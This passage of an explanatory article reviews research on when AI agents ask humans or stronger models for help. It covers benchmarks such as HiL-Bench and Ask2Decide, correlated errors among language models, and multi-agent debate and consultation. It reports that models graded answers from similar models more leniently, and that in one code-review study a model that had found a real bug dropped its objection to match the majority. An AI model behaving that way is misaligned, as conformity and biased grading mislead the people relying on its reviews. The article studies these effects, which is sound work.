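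Instructions also affect whether agents ask. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in coding products that developers use. With the default settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 passed 7% of the tasks and Claude Code running Opus 4.7 passed 3%. The agents hardly used the products' tools for asking the user questions, in some cases because the product discourages or blocks questions once the agent moves from planning to coding.

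The researchers then added a separate question tool and detailed guidance on when to ask. Codex did best when it was told that it would fail the task if it did not ask, and was forbidden to infer answers from the existing code. With this wording, its questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7 per attempt and its pass rate from 7% to 53%. The same wording raised Claude Code's pass rate only to 12%, and no wording raised it above 15%. Removing the permission to settle doubts from the codebase helped Claude Code more, but did nothing for Codex.

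Trinh and colleagues conclude that agents ask well enough but don't know when to ask. The Codex result only partly fits this. HiL-Bench tasks contain fewer than four gaps on average, so an agent that passes half of them with 4.7 questions per task can evidently find many gaps when told to look. Much of its earlier failure to ask was a habit that a paragraph of instructions could change. But ordering an agent to ask is a crude remedy, and HiL-Bench favors this approach because every task has at least three gaps. The benchmark never tests whether an agent refrains from asking when it already has all the information it needs.

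### The scores in December 2026

Agents have improved quickly since April. On Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 led on 5 December with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra had 65.3% and the best Gemini model 62.0%. The score column is unlabelled, but the numbers are consistent with pass rates over three attempts. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex's 4.3% is close to its pass rates in April and far below its Ask-F1.

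Part of the rise may come from changes to the test, because the leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 38.3% while the text above it still gives the model's combined pass rate as 24%. Comparisons within the current list are safer. On that list, Anthropic's models went from 38% with Opus 4.6 to 77% with Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's went from 4% with GPT-5.3-Codex to 65% with GPT-6 Astra. Better programming ability explains only some of this, since the older models could already solve most of the tasks when they had full information. The newer ones must also be asking better questions or making better use of the answers.

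It is less clear how far the improvement extends beyond this benchmark. Two thirds of the tasks are public, and Elfeki and colleagues published a method for training on them. Each agent in the leaderboard runs is also told that a knowledgeable human is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve. The default settings in the *HiL-Dynamics* tests gave agents less encouragement to ask, which may be one reason GPT-5.5 passed 7% of tasks in Codex but scores 39.7% on the leaderboard.

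A gap remains even with the encouragement. Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on a benchmark of fully specified software tasks and 57.0% on HiL-Bench. Gemini 4 Argon scores 99.2% and 62.0%. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the software around the models differ, but an inability to write the code can't explain a gap of about 40 points.

### What the simulated human leaves out

In HiL-Bench, a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, plays the human. It compares each question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question targets one of them, it returns the stored answer, which is always correct. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". This makes the scores repeatable and isolates the agent's judgement about when to ask, but the agent never has to choose whom to ask, wait for a reply, or deal with an uncertain answer. HiL-Bench tests premise 1 of the argument for asking and assumes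 that the respondent knows the answer and tells the truth.

The gaps also differ from the one in the pharmacy errand. HiL-Bench withholds values, makes them ambiguous or gives conflicting ones. The pharmacy's web page gives a clear value that nothing contradicts, but it may be false.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or rostering staff. The agent receives a request and the organisation's records, and a respondent knows what is different today. Nearly half of the hidden facts change a number in the problem, for instance by moving a vehicle's return deadline from 11:40 to 10:00.

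The benchmark also measures what Ask-F1 leaves out, namely how much each fact matters. For every hidden fact, a solver computes the *regret* of not knowing it:

regret = min over all plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

The loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. The formula finds the plan whose worse outcome is least bad, and the regret is the loss in that outcome. If a single plan is best either way, the regret is 0 and there is no reason to ask. Regret is a worst-case measure related to the value of information, and it needs no probabilities. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so its regret is 0 when the agent knows the other facts. The price of maltose changes the best recipe, and its regret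 is 0.093.

Tang and colleagues then paired facts that matter with "twins" that sound just as important but don't matter. In one task, vehicle 1 returning early changes the best plan, but vehicle 2 returning early does not. The four frontier models they tested uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins. The models were choosing questions largely by how important a fact sounded. Between 58% and 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5–28% when they had every fact from the start. Telling a fact from its twin takes calculation, which makes this a harder test than spotting an undefined word. But the agents had a solver for the calculation, and they knew that someone would carry out and score their first plan.

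Ask2Decide also tested agents with real people in place of the simulated respondent, in 79 sessions with 19 participants. People whose agent had just proposed a wrong plan left the correcting fact out of 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. On 22 tasks, one agent's first plan was impossible in 33% of sessions with people and 48% of runs with the simulated user. After revisions, 7.6% of final plans were still impossible with people and 6.1% with the simulated user. A benchmark with a simulated human can therefore overestimate or underestimate an agent's success, so HiL-Bench's 80% is not a reliable estimate of the success rate with a real colleague.

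### When to consult a stronger model

The same problem arises when the respondent is another model. Sowietzki and colleagues also tested how well agents time such requests without ARIA, their controller. In their setup a coordinating model directs the work, and in one condition it could call on the stronger advisor whenever it chose. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified, with the cost of running all 50 test tasks:

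| Who decides when to consult | Consultations per task | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (working model alone) | 0 | 18% | $11.48 |
| The coordinating model | 0.41 | 29% | $15.77 |
| Chance | 2.53 | 28% | $17.33 |
| Fixed rules (start, end, when stuck) | 2.75 | 41% | $21.50 |
| ARIA | 2.78 | 48% | $22.09 |
| Nobody (stronger model does all the work) | 0 | 62% | $45.90 |

When left to itself, the coordinator asked less than once every two tasks. It also asked rarely on other tasks, making 0.61 requests per task on Terminal-Bench, a set of varied command-line jobs, and 0.48 in customer service. It tended to ask late. On SWE-bench, 77% of its requests came in the last third of the job, compared with 47% of ARIA's.

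Yet letting the coordinator decide when to ask solved slightly more tasks than asking at random times, with about a sixth of the consultations. The comparison is not exact, because the two conditions fed advice into the work in somewhat different ways, but it suggests that the coordinator recognised some of the moments when help was useful and let most of the others pass. The GPT models in HiL-Bench's software tasks similarly asked few questions, most of them relevant.

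ARIA's advantage depends on the tasks resembling one another. On Terminal-Bench it solved 34.7% of tasks, the same as the fixed rules and only four points more than chance, and results varied by about five points between runs. Separately trained copies of ARIA also disagreed about many situations. They agreed most clearly about the moment just before handing in the work, when the latest output showed no error and the agent had already taken advice once. Eight of the nine copies chose to consult again. In the pharmacy errand, the matching moment comes just before the agent pays the courier, when everything on the screen looks fine.

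All of this comes from one pair of Gemini models. A coordinator built on a newer model might ask more readily, as the HiL-Bench leaderboard suggests.

### Why Claude Code's questions look better in practice

Usage data seem more encouraging. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as users interrupted, according to the study's summary, reposted by CFA UK, an association of investment professionals. Anthropic infers that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty. But three months later, Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Code passed 3% of HiL-Bench tasks with its default settings.

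These findings are compatible because Anthropic counted how often the agent asked, while HiL-Bench measures whether it asked about the right gaps. For example, an agent might work on 100 coding tasks that each rest on one false assumption. If it stops in 20 of them to ask which layout the user prefers, and users interrupt it in 10, it has asked twice as often as users interrupted. Its recall is still zero, because it never asked about any of the false assumptions.

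The number of interruptions is also a poor measure of how many questions a job needed. Users can interrupt only if they are watching and notice a problem. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, and more than 40% of experienced users' sessions ran with every action approved automatically. In 17% of interruptions, the user stopped Claude because it was slow, had hung or was doing too much, which had nothing to do with missing facts.

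The most common reason for interrupting Claude in the study, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that Claude sometimes failed to ask questions. Some of those corrections probably concerned plain mistakes that no question would have prevented. In the other cases, the user had a fact that the agent needed, and the agent was carrying on without it. Researchers can't tell from the logs how often this happened when nobody was watching. To count those cases, they would have to review finished sessions, list the agent's assumptions and check which ones were false.

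## How much a second model's agreement proves

An agent that doubts the pharmacy's listing can most easily ask another language model, which answers in seconds and takes up no one's time. If that model also concludes that the antibiotic is in stock, how much its agreement proves depends on whether it meets premise 2 of the argument for asking, which requires a respondent that doesn't share any error the agent has made.

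### The argument from numbers

The usual reason for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose several people vote on a yes/no question, each is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, meaning one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is then right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among three is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). With five voters this rises to 94%, and with nine to 98%.

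Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that the question has one correct answer, that every voter is better than chance, that all are equally accurate and that their errors are independent. If the voters are worse than chance, adding more makes the majority less likely to be right. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority about 35% of the time.

### What a match between two models is worth

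If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the models pick the same wrong answer in a third of the cases where both are wrong, or 1.3% of all questions. They therefore agree on 65.3% of questions, and their shared answer is right 64 / 65.3 = 98% of the time.

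Suppose each model is still right 80% of the time, but both err on 12% of questions instead of 4%, and when both err, they pick the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| One right, one wrong | 32% | 16% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| **Accuracy when they agree** | **98%** | **91%** |

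The models with shared errors agree more often than those with independent errors, but when they agree, they are more than four times as likely to be wrong. Agreement is even weaker evidence on yes/no questions, because two wrong answers always match. On those questions, the agreed answer is right 94% of the time when errors are independent and 86% when they are shared.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that connects the two cases. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

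share on which both err = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With error rates of 20%, this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so the 12% in the example corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

The same correlation shows how little a larger panel adds. Statisticians convert n correlated sources into an effective number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula for the effective number of models comes from averaging. The average of n independent measurements has 1/n of the variance of a single measurement. If every pair of measurements has correlation ρ, that fraction becomes (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. The effective number is the number of independent measurements whose average would have the same variance, which is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, five models count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent models, and a hundred count as 1.98. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which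 is 2 in this case, however many models are added.

### Do language models meet the conditions?

"Is there a box on the shelf?" has one correct answer, so the pharmacy question satisfies that condition. The others are harder to meet.

A model that beats chance on average may not beat it on a particular question. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 exam problems and found 160 that every model got wrong. On those problems, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, which is what random guessing among the nine wrong options would produce, to 100%. Models that trust the same outdated listing will also agree on a wrong answer, and adding more of them will only make that answer look better supported.

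When models differ in accuracy, a majority vote can be less accurate than its best member, even if their errors are independent. For example, if three models are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested all 455 three-model votes among 15 current models. On average, the vote scored 10 percentage points below its best member on a hard benchmark and 2 points below on an easier mix. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. An agent that knows which model is best for its question should ask that one instead of taking a vote, but it needs checked answers to find out which is best.

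The largest study of whether models make errors independently is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which analysed more than 350 models. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

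Choosing models from different companies reduced agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points on HELM. Accuracy mattered more. Kim, Garg and colleagues estimated with a regression that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both err. The effect of accuracy remained when they controlled for company and architecture.

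Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often just because both are right, so the researchers calculate how much two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, and then count only the excess:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

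"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

Faulty answer keys could account for part of these results, because two accurate models would both give the true answer and both be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had models estimate quantities, checked for this. An audit flagged 5.5% of its items as possible key errors, and removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

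Models also tend to grade similar models more generously. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, and the link remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. This correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the leniency, but an agent that picks a reviewer much like itself is likely to get generous marks.

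### Measurements from 2026

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) repeated the exercise in those two studies with nine newer models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the study treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent voters of the same quality. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

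In each of the panel's three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Telling the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Kohli estimates that panels of people would count as four to six independent voters, but that comparison favors people because the answer key is itself a human majority. The result for models doesn't depend on the key, since the nine models counted as 2.0 independent voters on a benchmark with fixed correct answers.

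Other tasks give different correlations. Chen measured up to 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Applying the formula to their correlations gives:

| Source and task | Models | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, forecasts | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
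| Chen, mathematics | 67 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Chen, programming | 18 | 0.27 | 3.2 |
| Chen, multiple-choice science | 52 | 0.25 | 3.8 |

The forecasting figure probably makes the models look worse than they are, because even ideal forecasters would miss the same surprises. Still, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

The effective number is only a rough guide because it relies on an average over pairs, and groups with the same average can differ in how often their majority is right. For example, suppose two groups of three models each answer the same four yes/no questions. In the first group, a different pair of models is wrong on each of three questions, and all three models are right on the fourth. In the second group, all three models are wrong on one question, and a different model is wrong alone on each of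 the other three. In both groups, every model is wrong on two questions and every pair shares one error, so the correlations between pairs are identical. But the majority is right on only one question in the first group and on three in the second.

Chen therefore counts how often all the models fail together, since no vote or other way of choosing among their answers can get those questions right. On the mathematics benchmark, all 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2%, about two and a half times the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. On multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right, but when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of those questions, there were ten that no model got right. The counts are small, but they are relevant because most of an agent's questions also come without answer options. Open questions do give wrong models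 room to disagree with one another, which would warn the agent.

Two models can agree because they make the same mistake. In the Colombian law study, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 also agreed on wrong statements more often than expected by chance.

Models from different companies therefore still share many errors, as Kim, Garg and colleagues found. The 2026 evidence that better models share more errors is weaker. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the effective number fell to 1.93, slightly below what the average correlation predicts for seven models.

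Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing a reviewer from another company helps. They trained simple classifiers to read true/false judgements from the internal activity of 15 open models. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Individual accuracy matters as much as correlation, so a less accurate reviewer may not help the agent, even if it comes from a different family.

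### Asking again, asking another model, asking a witness

An agent can also ask the same model again for a second opinion, which helps against random errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, repeated estimates from one model scattered independently around that model's average, so averaging them removes the scatter. But the averages were also wrong, and different models' averages tended to be wrong in the same direction (the correlation was 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values).

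Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't expose an error it makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They apply the term only when the model's standard answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning as that answer. As models in the Qwen and Llama families grew larger, their inconsistent errors became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. A method based on variation among samples detected inconsistent errors well, but performed at about chance level or worse on self-consistent ones.

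A model's agreement with itself is a poor substitute for evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on difficult science questions. On about three quarters of them, the model gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples, and those answers were wrong 48% of the time. That rate won't carry over to current models, because GPT-4.1 is old and the questions were hard for it.

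A different model can catch some of these errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 60% on HELM. Tan and colleagues count every question that Qwen got consistently wrong, including those that the much larger Llama model got right, and they require Llama to repeat the error in every sample. For the 60% figure, Kim, Garg and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong. In the worked example with shared errors, the second model repeats 7.2 / 20 = 36% of the first one's errors.

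Chen compared repeated answers from the best model with answers from six similarly accurate models. The error correlation was 0.80 for the repeated answers and 0.42 for the six models. With three answers from each side, the mixed models were about 2.7 points more accurate than the single model. On a mathematics benchmark where the models' errors were more alike, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

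However, resampling or switching models doesn't change the web page. If a model repeats the listing, the agent's estimate stays at 80%, as it does with the phone bot that always says yes, and asking ten such models doesn't change that. A yes from a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time raises the estimate to 0.72 / 0.74, or 97%.

| Cause of the error | Same model again | Different model, same page | Pharmacist who checks the shelf |
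|---|---|---|---|
| A random slip, such as misreading the quantity | Often catches it | Often catches it | Catches it |
| A fixed mistake of one model | Rarely | Often | Catches it |
| A misconception common to many models | Rarely | Rarely | Usually catches it |
| A page that is out of date | Only if the model notices the date | Only if the model notices the date | Catches it |

The pharmacist's advantage comes from checking a different source. If the pharmacist reads the stock computer instead of looking at the shelf, and the web page draws on the same computer, the pharmacist and the page can share an error, just as two models can. A second model that runs its own search may find a newer page and so provide independent evidence.

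### The case for a second model anyway

Shared errors make a second model less useful, but not useless. In the worked example with shared errors, the second model still gives a different answer on 64% of the questions that the first gets wrong. On yes/no questions, it reveals 40% of the first model's errors. In Kohli's panel, accuracy was 90.9% when all nine models agreed and 63.1% when at least one did not, so agreement was some evidence that an answer was correct.

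Whether the two models agree may be most useful for deciding when to ask a person. Suppose the agent acts when the models agree and otherwise asks a person who is always right. With the shared errors above, it asks the person about 21% of questions and is right on 93% overall. If it asked about the same number of questions chosen at random, it would be right on 84%. A cheap second model can therefore save much of a pharmacist's time, but if both models rely on the same outdated page, they will agree on the wrong answer and the agent won't call the pharmacist.

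A reviewer can also help because it is better at the task. In Sowietzki and colleagues' paper, for example, the advisor was a stronger model from the same family as the working model, and its advice still helped. Such gains depend more on the advisor's ability than on its independence.

Another check takes little extra work and needs no answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. For example, an agent could ask whether the page shows the item as available, then ask in a separate request whether the page shows it as sold out. If a model says yes to both, one of its answers must be wrong. With a correction for models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers, depending on the dataset. In the remaining cases, both models were wrong without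 contradicting themselves, and their answers could not be told apart from those of two models that were right.

All these figures apply only if the second model answers before seeing the first one's answer, since discussion can destroy whatever independence the models had.

### Products that compare models

Several companies now sell this kind of comparison. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's product blog, describes two features of Researcher, a tool that writes research reports. Both features use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In Critique, one model searches and writes a draft, and another checks the draft's sources, claims and completeness before producing the final version. In Council, two models research the same question and write separate reports, and a third summarises where they agree and differ.

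Microsoft tested Critique on 100 research tasks, with five runs of each. Critique scored 2.58 points higher than the single-model version of Researcher on factual accuracy, 3.04 higher on presentation and 3.33 higher on breadth and depth. The differences are too consistent to be chance, but they don't show that the reviewer had to be a different model, because Microsoft didn't report what happens when the first model reviews its own draft. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also graded the results, which could have biased the scores, since the judges in Goel and colleagues' study favoured models like themselves. gauravanand gives no accuracy figure for Council.

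Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a similar product called Model Council in February. According to Thomson Reuters, it sends each query to Claude, GPT and Gemini, and a fourth model combines their replies into one answer. Microsoft's version is more useful for someone about to pay a courier, because it keeps the separate reports and points out where they conflict. Those conflicts show which facts are worth checking by phone, and a merged answer can hide them.

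## What happens when models read one another's answers

An agent that wants several opinions on the pharmacy's listing can ask three models separately and count their answers, or it can show each model the others' answers and ask it to reconsider. If the models see one another's answers, a model that notices the two-day-old date can point it out to the other two. But that model may also drop its objection when it reads that the others saw no problem, and the agent then receives three matching answers instead of a split.

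### Multi-agent debate

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, proposed what became the standard recipe:

1. Several copies of a model answer the same question separately.
2. Software pastes the other copies' answers and reasoning into each copy's context and asks for an updated answer.
3. The software repeats the second step for a set number of rounds, by which time the copies have usually settled on one answer.

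In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model reached a total of 225 gems by guessing, while the other calculated 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. After reading that solution, the first copy corrected its number of rubies but got the number of emeralds wrong, giving a total of 560. In the next round, it accepted the correct total of 595.

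Three copies of ChatGPT that debated for two rounds solved 81.8% of arithmetic problems, compared with 67.0% for a single copy and 69.0% for a majority vote without debate. On school mathematics, debate reached 85%, a single copy 77% and the vote 81%, and the four-point lead over the vote is about as large as the margins of error. Du and colleagues also noticed that the models were rather "agreeable". Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

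### How much of the gain comes from the first vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of having several answers from the effect of discussing them. They ran five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks and compared three debate formats with a simple vote on the copies' first answers.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
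| Best debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote over the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Qwen's result depends heavily on arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the best debate format scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks the two were nearly tied, at 73.2% and 73.4%. For Llama, the vote led even when arithmetic is excluded. Debate therefore beat a single copy mostly because it started with five answers.

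Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent's belief works like an urn of colored balls. Suppose an urn holds three red balls for the right answer and two blue ones for a wrong answer, so the agent answers correctly 60% of the time. Reading another agent's answer adds a ball of that color. If the other agent is also right 60% of the time, the expected share of red balls afterwards is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before. This makes the share a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Further rounds can move individual agents toward right or wrong answers without changing the average.

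The proof assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasoning behind them. If right answers were more persuasive than wrong ones, debate would help. Choi and colleagues simulated this by using software to freeze an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, and Qwen's average rose to as much as 83.6%. That requires an answer key, which an agent in actual use doesn't have. When they instead froze answers that matched the majority, debate improved to about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the proof with a theory by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat the vote if some agent starts with the right answer, though much then depends on whether that agent keeps it.

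### The medical consultation study

Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, recorded every vote before and after one exchange. For each exam question, a model first names three relevant medical specialties. Three copies of the model, each playing one of the specialists, analyse the question separately and vote. Another call condenses their analyses into a report of three to five sentences. Each specialist reads the report and votes again, and a last call combines the three revised positions into one answer, for a total of nine calls.

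They tested three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on 1,272 questions from MedQA-USMLE, which draws on the US medical licensing exam, and 2,000 from VM14K, a Vietnamese benchmark. On MedQA-USMLE, the final answer was never more than 0.8 points more or less accurate than a majority of the first votes. The agreement among the agents changed much more:

| MedQA-USMLE, before → after consultation | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
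|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a unanimous vote | 81% → 97% | 90% → 96% | 56% → 84% |
| Accuracy of unanimous votes | 90% → 85% | 94% → 92% | 80% → 71% |
| Questions on which all three agree on a wrong answer | 8% → 15% | 5% → 8% | 11% → 24% |
| AUROC of agreement | 69 → 54 | 68 → 57 | 67 → 57 |

AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen wrong answer has less agreement behind it than a randomly chosen right one. Ties count as half, so a score of 50 is no better than a coin toss. Across both benchmarks, AUROC fell from 62–69 to 54–57, and unanimity rose in every setting.

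This matters to a system that hands its doubtful cases to a clinician. Suppose Qwen answers 1,000 questions from MedQA-USMLE and hands over the 200 with the least agreement. If it measures agreement by the first votes, about 82 of the 800 answers it keeps will be wrong. If it uses the votes after consultation, about 124 will be wrong, compared with about 134 if it picked the 200 at random.

The second vote is a poor guide to accuracy because a unanimous result gets the same score whether the first vote was unanimous or split. On MedQA-USMLE, unanimous final answers were right 81–94% of the time when the first vote had also been unanimous, but only 58–63% of the time when it had been split two to one. On VM14K, the ranges were 66–80% and 42–51%.

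In those two-to-one splits, a lone agent with the right answer gave it up for the majority's wrong one in 59–72% of cases. A lone agent with a wrong answer switched to the majority's answer only slightly more often, in 63–78% of cases. Nguyen and colleagues then replayed the votes in a simulation, which showed that the harm came from agents converging regardless of who was right. When only the wrong dissenters switched, nearly as many votes ended up unanimous, but the AUROC stayed at 61–68. When right and wrong dissenters switched at the same rate, it fell to about 55–57 on MedQA-USMLE and to about 54–55 on VM14K.

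Unanimous agreement became a less reliable sign of a correct answer even when the group combined three different models. On VM14K, such a group was unanimous on 40% of questions before consultation and 79% afterwards, while the accuracy of its unanimous answers fell from 86% to 74%. Most of the new agreement came from the smallest model moving toward the larger two, which made its own votes more accurate but meant that its disagreement no longer gave a useful warning of possible errors. Letting the agents read one another's full analyses instead of the short report didn't help much, and the AUROC still fell from 63 to 55.

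### Conformity or a second look?

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, tested whether conformity explains all of this by having seven models from seven companies judge whether pieces of code were correct. The models voted separately, then went through three rounds in which each saw the other six models' verdicts and short excerpts of their reasoning.

Shu followed 291 pieces of code on which every model gave a readable verdict in every round. The models agreed unanimously on 39.5% of the pieces before discussion and 95.2% after one round, while the majority's accuracy went from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the discussion, the majority was wrong on 24 pieces, and at least one model disagreed on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22 pieces, and no model disagreed on any of them. One model that had found a real bug dropped its objection because "the majority of reviewers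 correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

Shu then asked the models to take a second careful look without showing them anyone else's verdict. On the pieces used for this comparison, that alone produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity. When Shu showed them invented verdicts drawn at random, 89.5% of the changes went toward the invented majority. Much of the convergence therefore comes from asking again, and other models' verdicts influence its direction. Asking again may also explain some of the switching in the medical study, since neither of its variants separates the two effects. The 291 pieces were easier than the original 600, because models often failed to give a readable verdict on the disputed ones.

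In another test, Shu replaced one model's vote with the result of running some of the code's tests. Before the discussion, this corrected the majority's verdict in 8 of 2,037 substitutions. Afterwards it never changed the verdict, because one vote out of seven can change the outcome only when the split is four to three. An agent that counted the pharmacist as one vote among seven models would have the same problem, so a pharmacist who has looked at the shelf should be able to overrule the vote.

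### Vote first, discuss later

The agent should record every vote before any model sees another's answer, use those votes to decide which cases go to a person, and hold a discussion only where the votes differ. Given Shu's results, it should also record the votes before asking any model to reconsider.

The rule also saves money by reducing the number of calls. When Nguyen and colleagues stopped as soon as the first three votes matched, the average number of calls per question fell from nine to between 4.5 and 7.0, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the full procedure. Agreement among the first votes could still be used to detect wrong answers, with an AUROC of 62–70.

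The discussions that remain may not help much. On questions split two to one, consultation changed accuracy by between −3.5 and +1.6 points compared with the first majority, even though at least one agent had been right on 69–93% of them. Nguyen and colleagues also sampled five separate answers from one model and consulted only if fewer than four agreed. This was clearly better than consulting on every question in five of six settings, but clearly better than voting over the five samples in only one.

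Other arrangements have also gained little accuracy from extra computation. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), accuracy ranged only from 39.9% to 42.2% across several ways of having agents review answers, while the number of tokens they used varied by a factor of 10.7. If three models disagree about whether a listing means the antibiotic is available today, phoning the pharmacist is probably a better use of the agent's effort than having the models debate.

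A unanimous first vote can be wrong, especially when the models share errors before any discussion. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, found that 13.4% of unanimous votes on MedQA were wrong. No measure of agreement can identify these votes, because every unanimous vote gets the same perfect score. Their system checks whether the reasons behind the votes fit together, then searches for counter-evidence and tests whether the consensus holds up against it. This raised the AUROC for separating right from wrong unanimous votes from 50 (chance) to 69.6.

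The evidence for the rule is also fairly narrow. The medical study tested one round of consultation with three open-weight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, and its standard procedure shared only the opening of each analysis. All the questions were multiple-choice exam questions with four options. Results could differ for proprietary models, models that reason at length before answering, and open-ended cases.

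### When discussion helps

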